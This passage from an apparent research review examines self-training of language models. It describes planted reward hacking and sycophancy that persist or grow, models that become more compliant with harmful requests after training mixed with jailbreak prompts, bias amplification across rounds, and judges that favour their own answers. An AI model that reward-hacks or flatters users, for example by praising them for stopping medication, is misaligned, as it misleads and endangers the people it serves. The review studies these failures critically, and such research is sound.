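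At 70B, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. This result is preliminary because there was only one seed per model, but it means that the reductions in small models don't reliably predict what happens in large ones.

Self-training also made models give more help with harmful requests, a change that nobody had planted. It raised their average score on StrongREJECT, a test where higher scores mean more harmful help, from 0.003 to 0.113. The score increased in 489 of 494 runs. One appendix passage wrongly describes this rise as an improvement in safety, as if higher scores were safer.

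### The growth of sycophancy

Training a model on its own answers might change it even without selection or scoring. To separate the two effects, Africa and Mani had four models write one answer per prompt, always using the most probable next token, and trained each model on its own answers without scoring them. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, whereas it rose by 4.2 points with self-confidence and 7.8 with self-refinement. Africa and Mani conclude that selection and scoring cause the increase in sycophancy.

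Their data only partly support this. Of the two methods that choose among several answers, self-confidence raised sycophancy and diverse decoding lowered it. Self-refinement and self-rewarding, which don't choose among answers, raised it more than self-confidence did. Even with unselected answers, sycophancy fell in only 6 of 20 runs (30%), close to the 25% for all the methods together. When Africa and Mani compared runs with the same model and seed, only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the unselected answers (by 7.2 points, p = 0.042). With several comparisons, one result at that level could easily be chance.

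The conditions also differ in how much randomness they used in sampling. The unselected answers used none, while most of the other methods sampled at a temperature of about 0.7. Self-refinement starts from a draft written without randomness, which Africa and Mani take as a sign that the revision step matters more than temperature. But the method samples the revision at a temperature of 0.6, so the result doesn't settle which matters more.

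The outside reward model is a cleaner test of selection, because it does pick the best of several answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, so selection probably favours it, but the average increase was just 1.5 points.

The starting model mattered more than the method. Averaged over the five methods other than ACT and BCT, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning, which usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), strongly protects against such increases.

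This comparison involves only one pair of models, and the averages suggest that the base version was unusual. The same methods raised sycophancy by an average of about 4.1 points across all five smaller models. Each model had about the same number of runs, so the other three, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, must have averaged an increase of only about 0.3 points. Almost all of the average increase therefore came from that one base model. Gemma and Mistral were base models too, so a lack of instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation.

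Instruction tuning can also make sycophancy worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies in which some forms of sycophancy increased after training on human preferences, possibly because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. So Africa and Mani's result suggests, at most, that an instruction-tuned model is less likely to become more sycophantic when it later trains on its own answers.

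### Why planted faults may fade

Africa and Mani think, based on indirect evidence, that most of the changes come from distribution shift, meaning that the self-generated training data differ as a whole from what the model usually writes, for example in style. They think this difference matters more than which candidate a method picks.

The fault was usually about as common among high-scoring answers as among low-scoring ones, with rates less than ten points apart, so choosing the top-scored answer should have little effect on how often the fault appears.

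Another experiment on reward hacking, using Llama-3.1-8B, varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16. A single candidate, which leaves nothing to select, worked about as well as any larger number. With self-rewarding, adapted here to choose among candidates, hacking fell by 22% with one candidate and 7% with sixteen. These seem to be relative reductions from a starting rate of 22.8%, and they match a starting count of 41 hacks in 180 responses. If so, the difference between one candidate and sixteen is only six responses.

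The sweep also fails to reproduce the main experiment. In the sweep, hacking rose when diverse decoding used two or four candidates, but in the main runs the same method with three candidates reduced hacking in the same model by 61 points. Results that disagree this much make it hard to draw any conclusion about selection.

Finally, they replaced some of the model's answers with answers from other models. When half came from an 8B Llama model without the planted fault, the reduction in hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When half came from the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. Better answers therefore don't guarantee a better result, perhaps because the larger model's style is less familiar to the smaller one. The 19.5% and 24.9% reductions both come from runs with no replacements, so the gap between them roughly shows how much the results vary by chance.

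Distribution shift is also a vague explanation, because it doesn't predict whether reward hacking will rise or fall. If a model usually cheats on a task, sharpening should preserve the cheating or increase it. Something else has to explain why reward hacking fell by 7.1 points when the model trained on unselected answers.

A simpler possibility is that further training of almost any kind weakens a recently trained behaviour. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, saw this happen to a desirable behaviour. They used two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to be less prone to harmful acts in their own interest, such as copying themselves out of a company's computers. One version had been trained only on example answers, while the other had first been trained on documents about the principles behind those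 answers.

They then trained both versions on their own answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions. At the worst point, the version trained only on examples had lost 88% of the improvement, and the other had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large and suggests that behaviour learned from a short round of examples is easily lost, whether good or bad. Africa and Mani trained faults into their models in much the same way, so faults picked up during a model's main training could be harder to remove.

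### Stable and brittle faults

Washing out can't explain why sycophancy grew, so Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens stable behaviours and weakens brittle ones. Stable behaviours appear however the model samples or formats its answer. Agreeing with the user works in almost any conversation, while a trick for passing one coding test is useless elsewhere.

On the same prompts, the KL divergence between the training answers of the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned Llama models was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, but the hacks varied widely.

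However, a difference between two models doesn't show how stable a behaviour is within one of them. The tasks also differ. Answers about greatest common divisors probably look alike whether or not they are sycophantic, whereas the reward-hacking tasks range from coding to choosing a grader. Africa and Mani made this comparison for only two of the four faults. Relying on a spurious correlation seems like a very stable habit, since the model reacts to the same word in every review, yet it didn't grow overall.

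Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment is brittle. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the topic it trains on, but that general misbehaviour is the more stable solution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky and safe financial advice. Misalignment seemed to vanish after only 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the answer lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared. They still consider the misalignment brittle, in the sense that it depends on superficial features of the data. Africa and Mani's methods also produce answers of different lengths and styles, which could similarly affect their measurements.

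None of Africa and Mani's explanations fits all the results, and the idea of stable faults also conflicts with the other two. If stability were enough to make a fault grow, sycophancy should have grown when the models trained on unselected answers, but on average it didn't. Africa and Mani therefore attribute the faults that faded to distribution shift, and the growth of sycophancy to selection or scoring. But answers with high and low scores were about equally likely to be sycophantic, and they argue elsewhere that when scores don't favor a fault, selection can't be the main cause of its growth.

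The effect on sycophancy may depend on whether the model was already sycophantic. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, a 2026 paper co-written by Africa, reports that methods related to ACT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that an ordinary model answers neutral prompts honestly, so training extends that honesty to prompts with a misleading cue, whereas in a model with planted sycophancy, training extends the sycophancy. This explanation is plausible in general but fits their own example poorly, because the neutral prompt there only asks for the greatest common divisor and contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

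### Harmful requests in majority-vote training

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested TTRL itself, which uses a majority vote. They mixed harmful requests into the AMC competition problems that a model was training on, as could happen if a deployed model learned from whatever its users sent. They did not plant a fault in the model. The requests were jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to do something it would normally refuse, and there were six for every ten mathematics problems.

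The researchers trained five instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on each of three collections of jailbreaks. They then used a separate safety model to measure how often the trained models complied with similar requests that weren't in the training data. Compliance fell in 13 of the 15 cases, stayed at 1% in one, and rose in one. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's compliance rose from 82% to 94% with one collection, but fell from 22% to 10% and from 36% to 2% with the other two.

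Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whichever response is more common at the start, refusal or compliance. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct complied with 74% of the requests in one collection before training and with none afterwards.

The program compared only the last token of each response, which can explain this. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful responses end in many different ways. Suppose 47 of 64 responses comply but have scattered endings, and the other 17 are refusals that end with the same token. The refusals can win the vote, and training then makes refusal more likely. In mathematics, a correct minority can win for the same reason when the wrong answers are scattered. TTRL therefore strengthens the response with the most common ending, which may not show the most common behaviour.

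The models also learned less mathematics. Khattar and colleagues extended these runs from 250 to 350 steps so that each model saw as many mathematics problems as in ordinary TTRL. Accuracy on AMC still ended 1.5 to 14 points lower than with ordinary TTRL in all 15 cases, and in 8 it was lower than before training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 6.5% to 14% with ordinary TTRL but fell to zero with one collection of jailbreaks. The smallest Llama model often called a question "a classic problem" and gave the answer 0, much like the collapsed models in longer runs on mathematics alone.

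The effect was different when the researchers added 50 ordinary, harmless instructions instead of jailbreaks. All five models became more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 2 to 16 points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models were rewarded for following instructions and became more compliant in general. But the reward only measured whether responses ended alike, so it may not have favoured following instructions. Training on mathematics problems alone mostly left compliance unchanged.

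In one test, the program gave a reward only when the winning answer was a number. When the training data for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct included jailbreaks, this rule removed both the change in compliance and the drop in math performance. This suggests that votes on the last words of open-ended responses caused both effects, at least in this small model.

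## Experiments on bias over repeated rounds of training

A small bias could become a large one if each model learns from text that the previous model wrote. This could happen within a company that trains each new version on the last one's output, or across the internet, where developers collect older models' text. Researchers have tested this by repeating the cycle for up to 20 rounds. Bias grew in several experiments, but in the broadest set of tests it usually persisted or faded. It grew reliably only when training favoured the newest model's answers over the original model's and each round continued from the last.

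### Political bias in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment in *Bias Amplification* with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The fine-tuned model wrote a replacement for every article, and they trained the next model on the replacements. They repeated this cycle for ten rounds and used a separate classifier to label the political leaning of each article.

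Before fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning and 47.9% were centrist. The right-leaning share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles, peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round of training on model-written text, and then levelled off. Over those rounds, the centrist share stayed at about a third, so left-leaning articles almost disappeared.

The writing also deteriorated. By the fourth round, the model's version of an article on Donald Trump's immigration policy kept repeating "He is a man of action" and attributed an order suspending the entry of refugees to Barack Obama. By the tenth, it was mostly the words "the president" repeated. The classifier was accurate on human-written articles, with a macro F1 of 0.92, but its labels for garbled text are probably less reliable.

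GPT-2 wrote the articles in this loop deterministically, presumably by taking the most probable next word each time, which is a form of selection even though no judge or vote was involved. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a simple example. Suppose 67% of a set of photographs are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and the pictures don't show which is right. A model that always gives the likelier label will call every new photograph a nurse. If there are as many new photographs as old ones, the nurse share rises to 83%. A model that picks labels at random in the same proportions as its training data keeps the share at 67%. In their experiments on language models, toxicity and repetition also grew less with random sampling than with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable text.

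A simulation by Wang, Wu and colleagues shows the same contrast. In each round, they fitted a curve to a large sample drawn from the previous round's curve. With ordinary fitting, the curve stayed the same for ten rounds. When they gave more weight to samples that were likely under the previous curve, the curve became narrower each round and moved towards the original bias. They assumed that fine-tuning weights samples this way, but didn't measure it in GPT-2.

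Mixing in human text helped. When a random 10% of the original articles went into every round, the right-leaning share was 41.9% after ten rounds, and the writing kept its quality. But in a second experiment, which began with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% despite the retained articles. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that bias can grow without a collapse in quality. That may be true, but the retained articles were all centrist, so the model may have learned to write centrist articles from them.

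They also argue that the two problems involve different neurons. The weights of 3,243 neurons changed along with bias and those of 1,033 changed along with quality, with 389 neurons in both groups. About 364 of GPT-2's 9,216 such neurons would be in both groups by chance, so the groups look unrelated even though they overlap.

### Loops in which users respond to the model

A deployed model can also affect who supplies its future training data. If it serves one group of users badly, they may stop using it, and later training sets will contain fewer of their questions. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* ("performative" means that a model's behaviour changes the data it later receives). They compared restarting each round of training from the original model with continuing from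 the latest one.

One task was to continue news articles. The first training set had 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles. The left-leaning share of the prompts then shrank each round, to simulate left-leaning users leaving. For comparison, other models trained on human-written text with the same changing mixture. The table shows what percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's continuations were right-leaning on a balanced set of test articles. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

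| Start of each round | Training text | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | Human-written | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Latest model | Model-written | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Original model | Human-written | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 |
| Original model | Model-written | 55.9 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

By the third round, model-written text had added almost 12 points of bias when training continued from the latest model, and about 4 when it restarted.

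This experiment is the best evidence that bias can grow without selection, because the procedure samples one answer per prompt and keeps it. The size of the effect is less certain because the models generated their test continuations deterministically, so a slight preference for right-leaning wording could appear in nearly every continuation.

The simulated departure of users made bias grow faster when training continued from the latest model, but the effect was less clear when training restarted. Because the departures followed a fixed schedule regardless of how well the model served each group, the experiment doesn't test whether bad service would make a group shrink.

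Wang, Cai and colleagues also measured disparate bias, the difference in accuracy between groups, by comparing easy and hard mathematics questions. The gap narrowed over the rounds, but this isn't necessarily an improvement. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on easy questions and from 40% to 30% on hard ones, for example, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30 even though the model does worse on both. Keeping the data from earlier rounds helped preserve mathematical ability and slowed the narrowing, so some of the narrowing probably came from worse performance.

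Their proposed remedy uses selection to counter the bias. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program scores each answer $\bar y$ to prompt $x$ by

$$R(x,\bar y) = \alpha_1 r_1(x,\bar y) + \alpha_2 r_2(x,\bar y) + r_3$$

where $r_1$ measures the quality of the writing, $r_2$ records whether the answer has the same leaning as the prompt, $r_3$ allows for further rules, and the constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weights. The program keeps high-scoring answers and generates extra candidates for the disadvantaged group. Wang, Cai and colleagues report that this reduces the growth of preference bias. It doesn't need the labels used in the final evaluation, but it does need some other way of detecting the bias, so it can't correct a bias that nobody has thought to look for.

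### Tests of seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested many more traits and training methods. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They planted seven traits in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters: sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, a tendency to give harmful advice, and pessimism about NVIDIA's stock.

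A model first learned a trait from a small set of examples, and the next model then trained on its outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the score of the first model with the planted trait.

The threshold keeps random variation in the judge's scores from counting as growth, but it also excludes slow growth. A model that starts above 85 can't meet it. GPT-2's right-leaning share rose by 13.9 points from the first fine-tuned model to its peak. A similar rise here would narrowly miss the threshold, although a share of articles and a judge's score aren't directly comparable.

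In supervised fine-tuning on chat answers, each round restarted from the original model, and traits mostly persisted or faded. The exceptions, where a trait grew, depended on tiny changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew in Qwen3-4B when 24 examples introduced the trait and each later round used 30 or 40 answers, but when 26 examples introduced it, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Traits stayed steady with larger samples. The mystical tone barely changed with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and in some runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

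Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents to imitate training on web text at a small scale. The three traits that made sense in this format grew in only 12 of 270 trials (4%). In Qwen3-32B, both the mystical tone and harmful advice grew with 30 documents per round, but persisted or faded with 50.

The third method was DPO. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the other from the original model, as if users consistently liked the newest version better. When each round continued from the latest model, traits grew across a wide range of settings. Optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly and cynicism moderately, but harmful advice barely increased. When each round restarted from the original model, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second round.

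Continuing from the latest model was not enough by itself to cause amplification. Document training on Qwen3-4B produced none, even though each round continued from the last. In supervised fine-tuning, hopelessness followed much the same pattern whether training restarted each round or continued.

### Failed replications and loss of coherence

Roe and colleagues repeated supervised runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the same first model but changed the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs (25.3%). This included 36 of the 60 runs for hopelessness and 7 of the 110 runs for other traits. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in 1 of 170 runs (0.6%).

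The second figure overstates how fragile the growth is. Going from 14 to 16 examples of hopelessness could raise the first model's score from about 5% to 40%, and two more examples could take it past 80%. Because the score was this sensitive, a retrained first model often didn't acquire the trait, so there was no trait to grow. The result shows that the whole procedure is hard to repeat by accident, but not that a model that already has the trait is safe.

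As a trait grew stronger, the models' writing also tended to get worse. Optimism reached nearly the maximum score in one supervised run, but the answers were mostly repeated emojis. Hopeless models apologised over and over. Roe and colleagues call this a natural shield, because a model that writes nonsense is hard to deploy by mistake.

Falling quality is an unreliable warning of growing bias, because bias can grow while the output stays coherent. With DPO, coherence scores often stayed high while traits grew, although sentences became much shorter. Sycophancy also tended to increase in Africa and Mani's experiments, and under supervised fine-tuning it could grow while the answers stayed fluent. Some of these models praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) likewise reports that demographic biases grew before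 standard performance measures showed any damage.

### Why preferring the newest answers compounds

Plain copying doesn't push a model in any consistent direction. If a model trains on its own random samples, the average gradient at the start is exactly zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] = 0$$

This follows because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. A small batch can still move the model by chance, which may explain why the rare cases of growth often involved only 30 or 40 examples. The result also assumes unmodified sampling. Lowering the temperature favours answers that are already likely, which introduces some selection.

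Preferring the latest model's answers to the original's does push training in a consistent direction, because it reinforces whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original. Suppose the latest model gives a superstitious answer 30% of the time and the original model 10%. In 27% of the DPO pairs, only the preferred answer is superstitious, while in 7% only the dispreferred one is. Training therefore increases superstition, even though nobody has rated the answers for it. If the latest model's rate reaches 60%, the figures become 54% and 4%, so the imbalance grows.

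A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let $d$ be the difference between the latest and original models in the log-odds of the trait, and suppose one round of training covers a fraction $s$ of the distance to its optimum. For copying, the optimum is the latest model itself. For DPO with these pairs, it lies $d/\beta$ beyond the model that starts the round, where $\beta$ is the constant in the DPO formula. The difference after the next round is then:

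| Training | Restart from the original | Continue from the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | $s\,d$ | $d$ |
| DPO, newest answers preferred | $(s/\beta)\,d$ | $(1+s/\beta)\,d$ |

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 0.03$, restarting cuts the difference to 30% of its previous size each round, while continuing increases it by 30%. After five rounds, the difference has almost vanished with restarting and nearly quadrupled with continuing.

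Roe and colleagues don't give this calculation, but it fits most of their results. Larger samples should bring $s$ closer to 1 in plain copying, and traits did last longer with more data. The calculation also suggests that a trait grows under DPO, even with restarts, if $s$ is larger than $\beta$. The exceptional run used settings that would increase $s$, but the calculation doesn't explain why growth in that run soon stopped.

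### Biases that a model already has

The conflicting results may be partly explained by the fact that the planted traits were foreign to the original models, whereas GPT-2 wrote few left-leaning articles even before fine-tuning. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) use iterated learning to analyse repeated training. Cognitive scientists use this model to study how languages change between generations. Each learner starts with the same prior beliefs, sees examples from the previous learner, chooses the most probable explanation for them, and produces examples for the next learner.

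They prove that a long enough chain converges on an explanation at a peak of the shared prior, whatever the first examples were. If a filter rules out some explanations, the chain converges on a peak among those that remain. The proof relies on each learner always choosing the most probable explanation, which is what amplifies the bias, as it did with the photographs of nurses. If learners instead picked explanations at random in proportion to their probabilities, one with a prior probability of 60% would appear 60% of the time in the long run, and the bias wouldn't grow.

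When every round restarts from the original model, that model supplies the prior, so the theory predicts that its existing biases will grow and planted traits will tend to fade. Much of the evidence fits this prediction, but none of these experiments compared an existing bias with a planted one under the same conditions. The amount of training data also differed, with Wang, Cai and colleagues using thousands of articles per round and many of Roe and colleagues' runs using a few dozen examples.

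In most of their experiments, Ren and colleagues put the previous model's examples in a prompt and didn't change any parameters. In one, however, they trained Llama-2-7B by DPO on its own answers, with another language model choosing the most helpful. Its answers became much longer than those of a model trained by ordinary RLHF. Asking the judging model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while keeping helpfulness high. This supports the claim that selection steers a bias, but is little evidence about copying without selection. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which applies the same theory to fine-tuning, argues that passing on a large sample (50,000 passages in its experiments) slows the growth of bias but doesn't eliminate it.

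### Real users and web-scale training

None of these experiments used feedback from real users. Wang, Cai and colleagues simulated feedback because they had no access to companies' data on user preferences. Roe and colleagues assumed that people always prefer the newest model, but users may tire of a trait as it becomes extreme, which would weaken or reverse the pressure toward it. Sycophancy is more worrying because users may keep rewarding agreement.

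The experiments are also far smaller than the training of a leading model. Roe and colleagues used short, single-turn conversations, and their document runs were many orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining. They found that more data tends to preserve traits without strengthening them, which is encouraging but may not hold at the scale of a leading model.

Web text also mixes human and machine writing. For this case, Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far bias can drift. If each round adds $m$ human examples and $k$ model-written ones, and a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most $\delta$, the total drift never exceeds

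$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

provided that $\delta$ doesn't increase as the dataset grows. With $\delta$ at 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points if half of the new examples are human, and 20 if only a tenth are. The proof assumes that the mixture of questions stays the same, so it doesn't cover a model that drives some of its users away.

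## Studies of models that judge their own answers

A model that selects its own training data can pass on its errors in judging answers to the next model, as well as its errors in answering. Researchers have tested whether models overrate their own work, and have trained models on their own verdicts or those of other models. They have found much less favouritism in recent tests than in earlier ones. But the training runs show that a judge can do harm without favouring its own answers, if it consistently rewards length or some other feature unrelated to quality.

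### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from elsewhere. In the simplest test, researchers show a judge two anonymous answers to a question, one of them its own, and count how often it picks its own. Many judges favour either the first or the second answer because of its position, so careful researchers show each pair twice with the order swapped.

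A strong model should usually prefer its own answers to a weak model's, so how often it picks its own answers isn't enough to show bias. If its answers are better on 80% of questions, a perfect judge will pick them 80% of the time. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings, known correct answers or scores from other models.

### Scores that rise during self-refinement

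*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far models overrate their own work as they revise it. In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticises it and writes a revision, which is kept only if the model scores it higher. The model's parameters do not change, but as in self-training, it selects outputs by its own judgement.

The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian. Each minor error cost 1 point and each major error 5, with a minimum score of −25. The bias is the average gap between the score $\hat{s}_i$ that the model gives its translation and the true score $s_i$:

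$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)$$

Most of the results used an automatic comparison with a reference translation as a proxy for the true score. A graduate student also rated 50 Yoruba examples from three of the six models, before refinement and after ten rounds.

| Model | Bias before refinement | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
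| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated it as being about four rats developing diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the student scored the translation −11. After two revisions, the rats were still developing diabetes and little had changed except the wording. The student still scored the translation −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

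Part of this growth would occur even with an unbiased judge, because a procedure that keeps only higher-scoring revisions tends to keep those the judge happened to overrate. The same effect occurs when picking the best of many samples. Xu and colleagues also tested this, and the bias of LLaMA2-7B rose from 8.75 with one sample to 20.9 with the best of 32. If all 32 candidates were equally good and the judge's scores had normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner would still be overrated by about 10 points on average. The growing gap is therefore a poor measure of favouritism, though it shows how unreliable a self-assigned score becomes after heavy selection.

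A paraphrasing test provides better evidence that models favour their own style. Three models rewrote another system's translations in their own words. The rewritten versions were worse, but all three models overrated them and judged them more generously than the originals, which GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated.

The models could often correct their errors once something else located them. When a program with access to the reference translation marked the errors but gave no corrections, translation quality improved for all three models tested. GPT-4's translation of the sentence about mice scored −1 after two revisions.

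### Whether models prefer their own answers for good reason

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on MATH-500, the MMLU knowledge test and a set of programming problems, all of which have correct answers. Each model compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. Models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks.

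Chen and colleagues call self-preference legitimate when the judge's answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful in the opposite case. On MATH500, about 97% of the self-preference of the largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, was legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

These figures are compatible because the model is rarely wrong. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is right on each of 100 questions, and the judge's own answer is right on 95. If it picks its own answer on 94 of those and on 4 of the other 5, then 96% of its self-preference is legitimate, yet it misses four of the five mistakes that training could correct.

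There is a difficulty with interpreting the harmful cases. They are, by definition, questions that the judge got wrong, so it may be unable to recognise a good solution no matter who wrote the bad one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked for a new verdict. Self-preference is then the excess

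$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's wrong answer})$$

For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that an independent panel of models, or GPT-5 in the case of summaries, preferred the competing answer.

| Judge and test | Picks its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
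| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The small Llama model seemed biased until the control showed that it picked other models' wrong answers even more often, about 38% of the time. The first row rests on only 20 questions. (It also isn't comparable with the 86% from Chen and colleagues, who counted final verdicts instead of averaging probabilities.)

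Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, with 16 models and more than 37,000 comparisons. It accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. The 89.6% appears to be an average of percentage reductions, in which a judge whose excess self-preference falls below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%. For the larger models in the table, about a third of the original effect remained.

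The two studies had different results on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found less harmful self-preference when judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, especially when the reasoning was long. With the control, Roytburg and colleagues found that ordinary step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects, and self-preference increased in several Qwen models.

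Controlling for problem difficulty changes the explanation for a judge's mistakes more than it changes the risk to self-training. Approving a wrong answer does as much damage when the problem is too hard for the judge as when the judge favours its own work.

### Comparisons between equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 instructions, mostly open-ended. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. They measured a judge's bias as the share of equally good pairs in which it picked its own answer whichever answer came first, minus a baseline from pairs written by other models.

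LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Altogether, eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

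The baseline can't fully remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. By definition, each pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, with a different answer as the target each time. A judge that never changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed would therefore have a baseline of exactly 50%, whatever style it preferred. If LongCat prefers detailed answers in general and also writes them, that preference still counts as self-preference. Llama-3.2-3B's near-zero bias is also misleading, because its baseline of 0.7% means that its verdict almost always changed with the order.

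Judges showed less bias when they compared the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five verdicts decided the winner. In four models with a strong bias, this method reduced it by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, while the average reduction for the other three was below 20%. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

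### When every candidate comes from the same model

Self-preference tests compare a model's answers with those of other models, whereas a self-judge usually ranks several answers that it wrote itself. If the judge raises the scores of all its own answers by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change.

When a model judges its own answers, favouritism distorts the choice only if some candidates get a larger bonus than others, for example because they are more typical of the model's style. A uniform bonus for the model's own answers matters when training mixes answers from several models. The judge may also make the same mistake that produced a wrong answer. If it leaves out the appetizer when checking the restaurant question, it will score the solutions that reach 96 above those that reach 108.

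A self-preference test therefore does not reliably show how well a model judges its own candidates, and training runs are more direct evidence.

### Training on the model's own scores

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a single model, Llama 2 70B, as both writer and judge. The method works as follows:

1. The model first learns from human-written examples of following instructions and from answers that people have ranked.
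2. It writes several answers to each new prompt.
3. It scores each answer from 0 to 5 against written criteria.
4. A program pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model writes and scores the answers for the next round.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reprints a scoring prompt of this kind. The prompt awards the first point for relevance, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. None of these three criteria explicitly requires the judge to check the arithmetic, so a clear restaurant solution that reaches 96 could easily earn the first two points. This may be one reason why, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), such methods perform poorly in mathematics. That paper instead has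 the model judge individual reasoning steps.

After three rounds of training, Llama 2 70B outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a reference model's. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became a better judge. This matters because a fixed judge would limit how much the method could improve the model's answers. The process started from human examples as well as the model's own judgement.

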